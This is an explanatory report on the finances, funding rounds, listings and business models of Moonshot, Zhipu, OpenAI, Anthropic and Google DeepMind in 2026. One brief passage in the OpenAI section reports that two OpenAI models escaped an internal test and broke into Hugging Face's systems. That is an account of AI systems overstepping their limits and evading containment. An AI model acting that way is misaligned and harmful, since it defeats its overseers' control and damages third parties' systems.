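Revenue then grew quickly. Overseas revenue overtook domestic revenue in February 2026. CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026) attributes part of the growth to OpenClaw, an agent that anyone can download and connect to the model they choose. Its Chinese users needed a cheap, capable model, and many chose Kimi's API. Annualised revenue reached $200 million in April and $300 million in June. It passed $1 billion in August, and Moonshot was aiming for $2 billion by the end of the year, according to 杨's *消息称月之暗面瞄准今年年底 20 亿美元年化收入* (2026).

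Most of the last jump came from K3. When Moonshot released the model on 16 July, it said that only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were better overall. Demand exceeded capacity within days, and Moonshot stopped accepting new users on the evening of 19 July, according to 钛媒体's *ARR 3亿美元的Kimi，为什么还在追着投资人要钱？*. Sacra reports that newer models from Xiaomi, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu have since overtaken K3 on benchmarks. Moonshot released an update, K3.1 Pro, in the autumn.

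Moonshot now makes money in three main ways:

- **Subscriptions.** International plans cost from $19 to $199 a month. The dearer ones allow more use and more agents at once. They cover Kimi Code, which edits and tests software in a developer's own files, and Kimi Work, a desktop program that can read a folder of quarterly reports and turn them into a spreadsheet or presentation.
- **API access.** Developers pay by the token, at prices far above DeepSeek's.
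- **Licence fees from other hosts.** A business that sells access to K3 needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates earn more than $20 million in any 12 months. Companies that run K3 only for their own staff don't.

Moonshot's licence is its largest departure from how DeepSeek does business. Anyone can host DeepSeek's models without paying, but Moonshot has signed revenue-sharing deals with smaller platforms, and in August it was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of what they earn from K3. At the 30% rate, a company that sold K3 at Moonshot's own price of $15 per million output tokens would owe Moonshot $4.50 and keep $10.50 to cover its costs and profit. Moonshot would earn its share without using its own chips to produce the tokens.

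The 30% was an opening position, and the cloud companies can offer other models instead. But K3 is hard to run without a large host. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips, which would cost about 150 million yuan for Nvidia B300s at 2026 Chinese prices. Most companies that want K3 will therefore have to rent it from Moonshot or from a host that may owe Moonshot a share. K3's weights are open, but its licence is much more restrictive than DeepSeek's licence for R1.

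### A cheaper way to read long texts

The move to agents worsened Moonshot's compute shortage. In the usual design, called full attention, a model compares each new token with every earlier one. A text of 100,000 tokens requires about 5 billion comparisons in each pass through an attention layer, and a text ten times as long requires about a hundred times as many. This is especially a problem for agents, whose texts grow with every tool call.

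Moonshot's researchers developed an alternative called Kimi Delta Attention, a form of linear attention. The model keeps a running summary of fixed size and updates it with each new token instead of going back over all the earlier ones, so twice as much text takes only about twice as much computation. But a small summary can lose details that the model needs later. Delta methods reduce this problem by comparing each new item with what the summary already holds and storing the difference, so that new information corrects old information instead of just being added to it.

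Kimi Linear, the design that uses this method, ran 6 to 10 times faster than full attention and gave better results on long tasks, according to ChinaTalk's summary of Yang's talk at the Beijing summit in January 2026. Moonshot made these measurements itself. The speed gain must be smaller for short questions, where full attention has little extra work to do. 澎湃新闻's *估值500亿美元！月之暗面计划8月启动上市前最后一轮融资* (2026) reports that Moonshot built K3 on a hybrid version of the method. K3 can take in up to 1 million tokens at once.

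The shortage of chips probably made this work more urgent, but it can't be the only reason for it, since any lab would like a model that runs faster. Lin Junyang of Alibaba argued at the same summit that labs with few chips have to improve their algorithms and computing systems together, while rich labs have little incentive to do so. DeepSeek made a similar choice in 2024 when it compressed the stored record of earlier tokens.

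Moonshot also changed how it trains models, using a method called Muon to adjust K2's parameters. This let K2 learn about twice as much from each token of training text. Liang had guessed in 2024 that less efficient use of data doubled the compute Chinese labs needed. A gain of this size would make up for that disadvantage, unless US labs had found something as good.

### What Yang says he wants

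At the January summit, Yang quoted a conversation with Kimi about why people should continue to develop AGI. Kimi's answer was that giving it up would mean giving up the upper limit of what human civilisation could reach, and that fear must not stop progress. This is a reason to want AGI eventually, but it doesn't show that a lab should build it as quickly as it can, since a ten-year delay would not lower that limit.

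Yang's more practical argument was about "taste". He said that intelligence, unlike electricity, can vary with the supplier, because tokens from two models can differ in quality and character. Liang's case for low prices assumes nearly the opposite, that customers get much the same thing from every lab. Each founder's theory suits his company's prices, and so far the market has supported both. Each lab had reached about $1 billion in annualised revenue by September 2026, although Moonshot charged far more for its tokens. K3's brief lead on benchmarks is better evidence for Liang. If rivals can match a model within months, Moonshot has to keep customers with its software and the character of its models, or keep producing better ones.

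In a letter to staff on 31 December 2025, Yang said Moonshot held more than 10 billion yuan in cash and that he thought it could raise more from private investors than on a stock exchange, according to 腾讯财经's *超额融资35亿美元，月之暗面逼近500亿估值*. He wrote that Moonshot was in no hurry to list because its latest rounds had brought in more than most stock-market listings do. He also said that API revenue from abroad had quadrupled since November. At the rate DeepSeek spent on infrastructure in early 2026, 10 billion yuan would last only a little over six months.

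### Funding and the Hong Kong listing

Moonshot raised far more in the following seven months than in its first two and a half years. The figures below come mainly from 金融界, Sacra, 腾讯财经 and TechNode.

| Date | Amount raised | Valuation | Investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Over $200 million | $300 million | HongShan, ZhenFund |
| February 2024 | Over $1 billion | $2.5 billion | Alibaba |
| Mid-2024 | $300 million | $3 billion to $3.3 billion | Tencent, Gaorong |
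| December 2025 | $500 million | $4.3 billion | IDG Capital, Alibaba, Tencent |
| February 2026 | Over $700 million | – | Alibaba, Tencent, 5Y Capital |
| May 2026 | $2 billion | $20 billion | Meituan's investment arm, China Mobile, Tsinghua Capital |
| July 2026 | $3.5 billion | $35 billion | – |

In early June Moonshot was seeking a valuation of up to $30 billion (Jiang, 2026, *Moonshot AI eyes US$30 billion valuation as China’s AI race intensifies*). It had hoped to raise $1 billion to $2 billion, but K3 came out before the round closed and demand for the shares rose. *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026) gives the resulting valuation in Singapore dollars, which makes it look higher than the $35 billion in other reports. By October Moonshot had completed another round at about $50 billion.

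That price is roughly 50 times Moonshot's annualised revenue. DeepSeek's second round valued it at about 92 times its annualised revenue, even though most of its investors got no vote. Those investors may expect DeepSeek to grow faster than Moonshot, or they may be paying for a better chance of owning part of the lab that reaches AGI.

Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong in the first quarter of 2027 and hopes to raise up to $5 billion. Bank of America is coordinating the sale, and China International Capital Corporation, Deutsche Bank and Goldman Sachs are sponsoring it. In September the company was considering a second listing in Shanghai because it needed cash and many other companies were waiting to list in Hong Kong, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing*. 腾讯财经 writes that Yang also wanted to move quickly because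 a successful model gives a lab only a short time to raise money on good terms. Rivals did catch up with K3 within months.

Moonshot first had to change who legally owned it. As with many Chinese start-ups, a holding company in the Cayman Islands owned its business in China. Bloomberg Law's *Moonshot AI to Overhaul Structure to Win Nod for Hong Kong IPO* (2026) reports that Beijing has tightened its rules for companies with this structure that want to list, and that Moonshot told shareholders in May it would dismantle its own. In mid-November it was still moving investors' stakes to its main Chinese company.

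Moonshot also faces an old dispute over Recurrent AI, a software company that Yang and Zhang Yutao had earlier helped to found and that received 9.5% of Moonshot's original shares. Recurrent and some of its investors accuse the two men of making false statements to Recurrent's investors and enriching themselves at the company's expense. They want compensation equal to 10.5% of Moonshot's original shares. Moonshot has declined to comment. DoNews, citing Reuters, reported that Moonshot's executives were negotiating with the shareholder in October.

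### How outside investors changed Moonshot's choices

The 2024 advertising campaign is probably the clearest effect of early outside money. Liang had found in 2023 that venture capitalists wanted products on the market soon. Moonshot's investors had paid a price that only a large business could justify. The company had almost no revenue, so user growth was the best evidence it could offer them. Nobody has shown that the investors asked for the campaign, and Yang may have wanted it himself. They also let him abandon it, and several invested more afterwards.

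Raising money early also meant selling more of the company for less. Investors in February 2024 got about 40% of Moonshot for $1 billion, if the reported valuation includes their investment. DeepSeek waited until it was famous, and in October 2026 it sold about 17% of itself for roughly fifteen times as much. Waiting also let Liang refuse to give most investors a vote. Moonshot had to send its shareholders a resolution to approve its listing. The number of votes Yang controls isn't public, but he can't treat the listing as his decision alone.

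Moonshot charged for its product because it had no other income and no rich owner. It would have needed subscriptions and licence fees sooner or later, even if its investors had been very patient. DeepSeek could leave its chatbot free and its models free to host because High-Flyer covered the losses. Fortune (2026) wrote in July that this backing meant DeepSeek didn't really need outside funds. That was true in its first years, but less so once it was spending more than a billion yuan a month on infrastructure.

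DeepSeek's actions in 2026 support this explanation. As its costs outgrew its founder's fortune, it raised API prices, built coding agents and prepared to go public, much as Moonshot was doing, even though its new investors had almost no power to demand these changes.

Outside investors seem to have made the least difference to research. Moonshot spent its money on new attention and training methods while it was losing users and earning almost nothing, and it gave away the weights of the resulting models. It also took a bigger risk on model size than DeepSeek did. K3 has several times as many parameters as V4.1-Flash, although Moonshot had raised only about $4.7 billion when it released K3. DeepSeek had by then raised $7.4 billion in its first round alone, according to Fortune.

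## Zhipu: pursuing AGI as a listed company

Zhipu has been publicly listed since January 2026, while DeepSeek and Moonshot are still preparing to list. Its shares rose to more than 25 times their issue price in under six months, then fell almost 90% from that peak by late November. Over the same period, Zhipu's revenue grew quickly, and it spent more than twice its revenue on research. Listed companies must publish their accounts, so outsiders can follow Zhipu's finances much more closely than those of the other two labs.

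### From a university lab to a company

Tang Jie built AMiner, an academic search system, before he turned to large models. By 2019 his lab at Tsinghua was doing well internationally in knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between people, places and things. The lab put that work aside and moved everyone to large models. With the university's support, the founders registered Zhipu on 11 June 2019. The company's English name was Knowledge Atlas Technology until 2026, when it became Z.AI Co., Ltd.

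Tang told this story at AGI-Next, the Beijing summit that Tsinghua and Zhipu hosted on 10 January 2026, two days after the shares began trading. He said AGI needs sustained effort and won't bring quick results. According to ChinaTalk's translation, he also warned that China's gap with the United States "might still be widening", because most American models are closed and success with open ones can mislead Chinese labs. The warning is more credible because the founder of a newly listed company had reason to say the opposite.

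For 2026 Tang wanted larger models, new designs for very long texts, a single model that combines different senses, and progress on memory and continual learning. By August Zhipu had trained GLM-5.3-Flash, a model with a new design, on more than text. Continual learning was still an open problem, as it was at DeepSeek.

Zhang Peng, the chief executive, sits on the board that reports to shareholders. In Z.AI's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), the board defines AGI as the sum of human intelligence rather than one person's. It expects AGI to eventually produce original knowledge comparable to the theory of relativity. That is a much higher bar than Tang's milestone of an AI that can take up an occupation.

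The board describes five steps towards this goal:

- **Chat** gives a single answer.
- **Coding** produces a program that either runs or doesn't.
- **Agents** finish a chain of steps and recover from their own mistakes.
- **Co-work** produces work that a professional would check rather than redo.
- **Autonomous AI** pursues long-term goals without supervision, which requires it to judge whether its own work is right.

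Zhipu places its current work between coding and co-work. Liang describes a similar series of steps, but Zhipu also gives dollar figures for its own, from $100 billion for chat to $5 trillion for co-work. These are Zhipu's own rough estimates, and it tells shareholders not to rely on them.

It also gives them a formula, in which the commercial value of AGI equals the upper limit of a model's intelligence multiplied by the number of tokens people use. Nobody can calculate this value, because intelligence has no agreed unit. Higher token use also raises the value in this formula, although Zhipu elsewhere counts using fewer tokens for a task as progress.

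### From installed systems to tokens

For years Zhipu earned most of its money by installing models on customers' own machines. Large companies and public institutions pay for this to keep their data in-house, and ChinaTalk describes Zhipu as focused on state customers. Installed systems brought in 84.5% of revenue in 2024, when one customer paid 59 million yuan, almost a fifth of the total. The share from installed systems fell to 73.7% in 2025 and 13.5% in the first half of 2026.

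API sales replaced them, rising from 29 million yuan in the first half of 2025 to 825 million a year later. Much of the growth came from programming, which uses far more tokens than conversation. In 2025 Zhipu launched the GLM Coding Plan, a subscription for developers that it counts as API sales. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* reported that the plan had more than 242,000 paying users.

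The table gives Zhipu's results in millions of yuan. The 2022 and 2023 figures come from summaries of the listing prospectus by the brokers uSMART and Webull, and the rest come from the company's own results.

| Period | Revenue | Research spending | Net loss | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 57 | – | 144 | 54.6% |
| 2023 | 125 | – | 788 | 64.6% |
| 2024 | 312 | 2,195 | 2,958 | 56.3% |
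| 2025 | 724 | 3,180 | 4,718 | 41.0% |
| First half of 2026 | 954 | 2,131 | 2,072 | 26.4% |

Zhipu's net loss for 2025 overstates how badly the business did, because it includes 937 million yuan for a change in the book value of early investors' stakes and 558 million for staff shares. Without such items, the adjusted loss was 3.18 billion yuan in 2025 and 1.96 billion in the first half of 2026. The half-year adjusted loss grew by 12% from a year earlier, although the official net loss shrank. Revenue grew much faster, so the adjusted loss per yuan of revenue fell from 9.2 yuan to 2.1, according to 虎嗅's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026).

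Zhipu lost almost three times as much in six months as DeepSeek lost in seven, but it didn't necessarily spend more. Zhipu rents most of its compute and records the cost as an expense straight away, while DeepSeek buys servers and spreads their cost over several years. Zhipu's capital spending in the half-year was only 391 million yuan, most of it to buy a company that owned property, compared with DeepSeek's 11 billion yuan for infrastructure.

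Renting chips probably also helps explain why Zhipu kept only 24.6% of its API revenue after direct costs, while DeepSeek kept 82.9%, because the rent includes a profit for the chips' owners. Zhipu reported that its average API price had doubled since the start of the year and that the cost of serving a token had fallen by 80%. If both changes had applied to all its sales throughout the half-year, its API margin would have risen from 18.9% to above 90%, so most of the saving probably came late in the period or applied to only some models.

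虎嗅 reports that management has confirmed that the $1.6 billion of annualised revenue announced in August was that month's API revenue multiplied by twelve. If August's gross margin matched the first half's, the month's gross profit would have covered about three-fifths of a month's research spending.

### Why Zhipu listed so early

Before listing, Zhipu raised more than 8.3 billion yuan in eight private rounds. Mak argues in a Reuters Breakingviews column that more private money was hard to find because American investors had pulled back from China and the government was putting its funds into fields such as chips and aerospace. MiniMax, another unprofitable Chinese lab, also listed in Hong Kong.

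Listing also freed Zhipu from an obligation to its early investors, who had the right to ask for their money back under certain conditions. At the end of 2025, the company recorded this obligation as a liability of 10.1 billion yuan, but it held only 2.3 billion in cash. When Zhipu listed, those rights ended and the investors received ordinary shares.

The sale raised HK$4.35 billion, according to Linklaters (2026), the company's lawyers. Extra shares sold under an option for the banks brought the total to HK$5 billion, for just under 10% of the company. Zhipu assigned 70% of the net proceeds to research on general-purpose models and 10% each to its computing platform, its partners and investments, and its everyday costs. The research share of the original sale was about 2.6 billion yuan, enough for a little over seven months of research spending at the pace of early 2026.

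### A rising and falling share price

The table combines prices from China Daily (2026), 虎嗅, the interim results, 东方财富网's *智谱(02513)盘中跌超10% 成交额超32亿港元* (2026) and National Business Daily. The approximate values are the price multiplied by the number of shares at the time.

| Date in 2026 | Share price, HK$ | Value of Zhipu, HK$ billion |
|---|---|---|
| 8 January, first close | 131.5 | 58 |
| 22 June, peak | 2,980 | about 1,330 |
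| 9 July, sale of new shares | 1,588 | about 740 |
| 31 August | 1,195 | 556 |
| 13 November, during trading | 412.2 | about 200 |
| 24 November, during trading | 329.4 | about 160 |

GLM-5.2 set off the last part of the rise in June. Li (2026), in *Z.ai's HK$1tn rally tests China AI boom*, asked whether investors had recognised a real advance or were bidding for too few shares. Shares probably were scarce. Eleven investors had agreed in advance to buy HK$2.98 billion of the January offering, and Hong Kong normally requires such "cornerstone" investors to hold their shares for six months. If earlier shareholders couldn't sell either, only about 17 million shares, less than 4% of the company, were free to trade, so a modest amount of buying could move the price a long way.

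Zhipu used the high share price to raise more money. On 9 July, a day after those six months would have ended, it arranged to sell 19.78 million new shares for HK$31.4 billion (27.2 billion yuan). It raised six times as much as in January for less than half as many shares. Cao (2026) reported in *Shares soar as Zhipu AI and Iluvatar CoreX launch secondary placements* that the share price rose on the news. By 24 November, the new shares were worth 79% less than the buyers had paid.

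In September or October Zhipu also sold 20.14 billion yuan of convertible bonds, which appear in its share return for November, *股份发行人证券变动的月报表2026年11月* (2026). That is enough to fund more than four years of research at the early 2026 rate of spending. The bonds pay no interest and fall due in 2027. Until then, holders can exchange them for shares at HK$892.5 each, but the share price would have to almost triple from its 24 November level to make that worthwhile. Otherwise Zhipu will have to repay the bonds in cash. Zhipu may still hold much of the money it raised, but it can't treat the bond money as permanent funding.

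The fall also affects Zhipu's plan for a second listing, in Shanghai. In June it was seeking 15 billion yuan on the STAR Market, mainly to develop models, according to Caixin Global (2026). *China's Zhipu AI plans to apply for Shanghai's Sci-Tech Board listing*, by Wu and Singh, described a plan to issue at most 38.8 million shares, or 8% of the company, which was then worth $83 billion. At the 24 November price, that many shares would raise only about 11 billion yuan, though Shanghai investors might pay more. Zhipu had not listed in Shanghai by the end of November.

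At that price Zhipu was worth about $21 billion, or 13 times its August annualised revenue. A month or so earlier, private investors had valued Moonshot at about 50 times annualised revenue and DeepSeek at 92 times. They may have expected those labs to do better than Zhipu, or private valuations may not yet have fallen into line with the public market. If Moonshot lists in early 2027, its share price will show whether public investors value it as highly.

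### Has the listing changed how Zhipu works?

A listed company has to publish its accounts and disclose its risks. In its annual results, Zhipu calls itself a laboratory "driven by the faith in AGI" but also warns of "substantial uncertainties" about achieving it. Investors also judge the company against forecasts. First-half revenue was 954 million yuan, well short of the expected 1.35 billion, according to 金融界's *智谱上半年营收9.539亿元 同比增长约400%* (2026), although the operating loss was smaller than expected.

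Zhipu's shortage of compute explains its price rises better than pressure from shareholders does. In February 2026, a month after listing, it raised the price of the Coding Plan by 30% and ended discounts for new customers. By March its API prices were 83% higher than at the end of 2025. DeepSeek, which had no public shareholders, raised its prices even more steeply in August. Zhipu released GLM-5.3-Flash that same month at a tenth of GLM-5.2's price, so it was still willing to compete on price.

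DeepSeek and Zhipu do describe their prices differently. Liang told DeepSeek's investors that he could charge more but chose not to. Zhipu presents higher prices as proof that customers value its models.

There is no clear sign that the listing sped up releases. Zhipu published six main versions, from GLM-4.6 to GLM-5.3, in about 11 months, starting before the listing. However, a good release can now bring in a lot of money for research. GLM-5.2 came out in June, shareholders authorised the sale of new shares on 22 June, and the company raised HK$31.4 billion three weeks later. Moonshot also raised more money after K3 came out, so a private lab has a similar incentive. But Zhipu's investors can react within hours. On 24 November, the day after GLM-5.4 came out, Zhipu's shares rose by as much as 15% but were down 3% before noon.

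The share price also matters to employees. At the end of November, staff were waiting to receive about 1.2 million shares, which would have been worth HK$3.6 billion at June's peak but less than HK$400 million at the 24 November price. Liang will face the same problem if DeepSeek's shares fall after it lists.

Public shareholders haven't made Zhipu cut research, which grew by a third in the first half of 2026 while marketing costs fell. But the company has spread its efforts widely, although its board claims that it never diverted resources into many product lines. It sells a phone agent, an agent that users can install with one click, a coding tool and two kinds of subscription, and it is testing products for security, law, finance and education. DeepSeek would probably have turned down several of these products, but some of them help train Zhipu's models by supplying real tasks whose results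 software can check.

### Does Zhipu release its models willingly?

Liang told DeepSeek's investors that Zhipu's open release had "a feeling of being forced", according to 李 and 温. He is a competitor describing another company's motives, but Zhipu did have more to lose. In early 2025 it still depended on companies and public institutions that paid for installed models, and DeepSeek's R1 was a strong model they could get for free. If Zhipu had kept its models closed, many of these customers might have switched to DeepSeek's.

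Open weights are also riskier for Zhipu's newer API business. Liang argues that a lab can safely publish its models if other hosts can't serve them more cheaply. Zhipu spends about three-quarters of its API revenue on direct costs, so a host with lower costs could easily undercut it.

Zhipu gives different reasons for releasing its models openly. It says that wide distribution gives it information from real tasks, which it needs to improve its models, and that outsiders can't check a model's safety unless it is open. Both reasons are plausible, and the first is commercial, much like Liang's point that openness helps to keep researchers. Zhipu does restrict its most sensitive cybersecurity abilities to verified researchers and institutions.

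Zhipu's record is evidence against a simple reading of Liang's remark. Its revenue from installed systems doubled in 2025 despite DeepSeek's release of R1, although the gross margin on them fell from 66% to 49%. Zhipu also kept publishing its models' weights after it listed, even though API sales had become its main business and shareholders might have preferred it to stop. Competition may have pushed Zhipu to open its models at first, but the company now seems to regard open models as a useful way to find customers.

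### The state and the US Entity List

State-owned funds were among Zhipu's investors before the listing. Their stakes became ordinary shares, which normally carry votes, whereas most of DeepSeek's state investors have no votes. Public institutions also buy Zhipu's systems, and the Beijing Municipal Government promotes the company. Its *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026) celebrates the listing as a milestone that puts the capital at the front of the global race. None of this shows that officials direct Zhipu's research. The company's reliance on public customers has probably fallen, because installed systems now bring in only about an eighth of revenue.

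In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List, after officials alleged that the company was working with China's military. American suppliers need a licence to sell restricted technology to companies on the list. eWeek's *Zhipu Leads China’s ‘AI Tigers’ With Hong Kong IPO* reports that this limited Zhipu's access to some US suppliers and technology. General export controls already kept the best chips from Chinese labs, so it is hard to tell how much difference the Entity List made.

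Zhipu now serves its models partly from a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese chips. GLM-5.3-Flash was the first model it served under very heavy public use entirely on such chips. The chips' small, slow memory made it especially difficult to process texts of a million tokens. Engineers rewrote the serving software with help from an agent that ran on GLM-5.3, and tripled its performance on the same hardware. Zhipu says that for coding, the cost per token is now comparable to that of mainstream imported chips. This makes the company less dependent on foreign hardware for serving customers, though not necessarily for training.

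The US decision had no obvious effect on total sales. Revenue more than doubled in 2025 and rose fivefold in the first half of 2026. The Entity List restricts what American companies supply to Zhipu, not what Zhipu sells, though it could still put off cautious Western customers. In August Zhipu offered GLM-5.3-Flash under the code name Ox-Alpha on OpenRouter and OpenCode, a coding tool. Within a week it was the most-used model on both. Developers had not been officially told who made it, so its popularity is weak evidence of how many would knowingly buy from a company on the list.

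## How four Western labs pay for the same goal

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Safe Superintelligence (SSI) also aim to build AGI or superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people). OpenAI sells to consumers and businesses, and Anthropic sells mostly to businesses. Google DeepMind gets its money from its parent company, while SSI has relied on investors' money and sold nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic are far bigger businesses than the Chinese labs. By autumn 2026, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu together had about $3.6 billion in annualised revenue, while OpenAI alone had $50 billion.

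### OpenAI: from donations to advertising

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab that depended on donations. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that AGI would take billions of dollars of compute, more than donors would give, so they set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control. Its first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit.

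When OpenAI launched its first paid API in 2020, it argued that sales would help pay for research and safety work. It also said an API let small companies use models too large for them to run, and let OpenAI cut off anyone who misused the models. After ChatGPT came out in 2022, the company put more emphasis on the argument that gradual releases give society time to adapt and show the lab how its models fail while the stakes are still fairly low. Only the argument about paying for research requires a large business, since a lab could learn a lot from a modest release that made no profit.

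OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. In *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), it also argues that adverts help keep a free version available to more than a billion people a week. *ChatGPT 广告年化收入运行率已达 10 亿美元* (杨, 2026) reports that the adverts appear mainly to users of the free version and of Go, a cheap subscription. OpenAI promises to label the adverts, prevent them from influencing answers and keep users' conversations private from advertisers.

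OpenAI's annualised advertising revenue reached $1 billion in August. It was $2 billion before the November shopping season and $3 billion just after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The highest figure is only about $3 a year for each weekly user and 6% of OpenAI's revenue. For now, adverts can help with the cost of serving free users but can't pay for much research. They also give OpenAI a reason to want people to use ChatGPT more, which DeepSeek lacks because its chatbot earns almost nothing.

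OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and took in $13 billion in revenue, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. Revenue grew to $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, but OpenAI was still far from making a profit, Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Although OpenAI is best known for a consumer product, business customers supplied more than half of that quarter's revenue, according to Blake (2026) in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*.

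OpenAI's annualised revenue then stalled. At the end of November it was the same as two months earlier and 20% below the company's target, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting relayed in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). OpenAI reportedly raised $11 billion in early November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). A month later it was struggling to complete a $20 billion round. Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) also puts its compute commitments at $750 billion through 2030. If OpenAI burns $45 billion a year, $11 billion would last it about three months, and everything DeepSeek raised in 2026 would last it about six.

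In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. The change removed the cap on investors' returns, which made the shares easier to sell and prepared the company for a stock-market listing. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26% of the shares at the time. On paper it can still overrule OpenAI's management, because it kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors and its safety committee can stop the release of a model.

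OpenAI's nonprofit board tried to use that kind of power in November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, played a key part in removing him and then helped him return, according to IT之家's *英伟达投资OpenAI联合创始人苏茨克维AI实验室SSI* (2026). Altman was back within days because nearly all the employees had threatened to leave. The board had the legal authority to dismiss him, but it couldn't run a lab without researchers. Liang faces much the same limit at DeepSeek, regardless of his voting power.

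OpenAI has published the weights of some smaller models but keeps its best ones closed. It also has stronger models than the ones it sells. *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (余, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model escaped an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models.

### Anthropic: business customers and programmers

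Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. It sells its Claude models mainly to businesses, and programming is one of the models' most important uses. On 26 October 2026 the company filed for a stock-market listing, which gave outsiders their first detailed look at its accounts.

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). The net loss was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that came from convertible notes, which are debt that holders can exchange for shares. As Anthropic's value rose, the notes became worth more, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company. The operating loss was only $693 million. For the first time, Anthropic's operations brought in more cash than they used, with a surplus of $3.9 billion.

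Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter, 45% more than in the second, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Together with the half-year total, this implies revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second. The operating margin, which excludes the cost of shares given to staff and some donations, fell from 19% in the second quarter to 11% in the third.

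Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October and still had $131 billion of it. But the company had committed to spending about $800 billion on compute, roughly twelve years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. It can afford that only if it keeps growing quickly or raises much more money. Its listing on 19 November raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), and the shares ended their first day 17% above the offer price (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

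Selling to businesses makes Anthropic depend on a few large companies. Its five biggest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Nearly half of its revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it. Nolan also reports that 5% to 7% of the year's revenue came from customers that Anthropic later found were breaking its usage rules. That is about $2 billion over nine months, which Anthropic could lose by enforcing those rules more strictly.

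Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company's public purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic tells investors about both a coming "age of miracles" and existential risks. It also warns that employees might leave if they feel it isn't living up to its values. Mowshowitz, who writes often about the dangers of AI, thinks the filing plays down both those dangers and how much profit Anthropic would give up for safety.

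The business plan in Anthropic's filing resembles what Liang told DeepSeek's investors. Anthropic wants its models to help build better models, which it calls "closing the loop", and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Liang made DeepSeek's own researchers the first customers for its next model for the same reason. Anthropic is under more pressure because it has promised its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars.

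Several groups share control of Anthropic. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board. The seven founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz thinks the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together, and that the trust will gain power once enough founders leave. Ordinary shareholders can't overrule either group. Business partners mostly hold shares without votes, much as Tencent does at DeepSeek. The main difference is that Liang can decide alone at DeepSeek, whereas Anthropic's founders have to work with one another and with a board they don't fully choose.

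Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) describes this as more important than OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and suggests it could lead some investors to value the shares lower. But OpenAI's operating company has had the same legal form since 2025, and under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce the public-benefit duty. The trust's right to choose directors is probably a stronger protection, as long as the founders and employees don't unite against it.

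Anthropic has never published the weights of a Claude model, so other companies can sell access to Claude only on terms Anthropic accepts. Unlike DeepSeek, it doesn't have to compete with hosts that sell its own models for less.

### Google DeepMind: money from a parent

Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014. Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, had given him a choice between spending his best years building a business to pay for the research and starting the research at once with Google's money. ChinaTalk takes this account from Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*.

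DeepMind's founders asked Google for an independent ethics board, a ban on military and surveillance uses, and considerable freedom from the company. According to 新智元's *诺奖得主Hassabis，也要走了* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on press reports, the ethics board met once. The founders then spent years trying to win back their independence. One plan involved $5 billion, including $1 billion promised by the investor Reid Hoffman, and a nine-member board with three seats each for DeepMind, Alphabet and outsiders. Google refused because AI had become too important to its search and cloud businesses, and the talks ended in 2021. In 2023, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI lab, Google Brain.

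On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind. He became chairman of the lab and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, and planned to work on AGI strategy and scientific uses of AI, according to Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. ChinaTalk reported that he had resigned, but he stayed at Google. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and the Gemini models. He is a senior vice president and reports to Sundar Pichai, the head of Google and Alphabet, so the lab no longer has its own chief executive. 新智元 relays a rumour from unnamed sources that Hassabis had wanted to leave altogether and would do so within a year.

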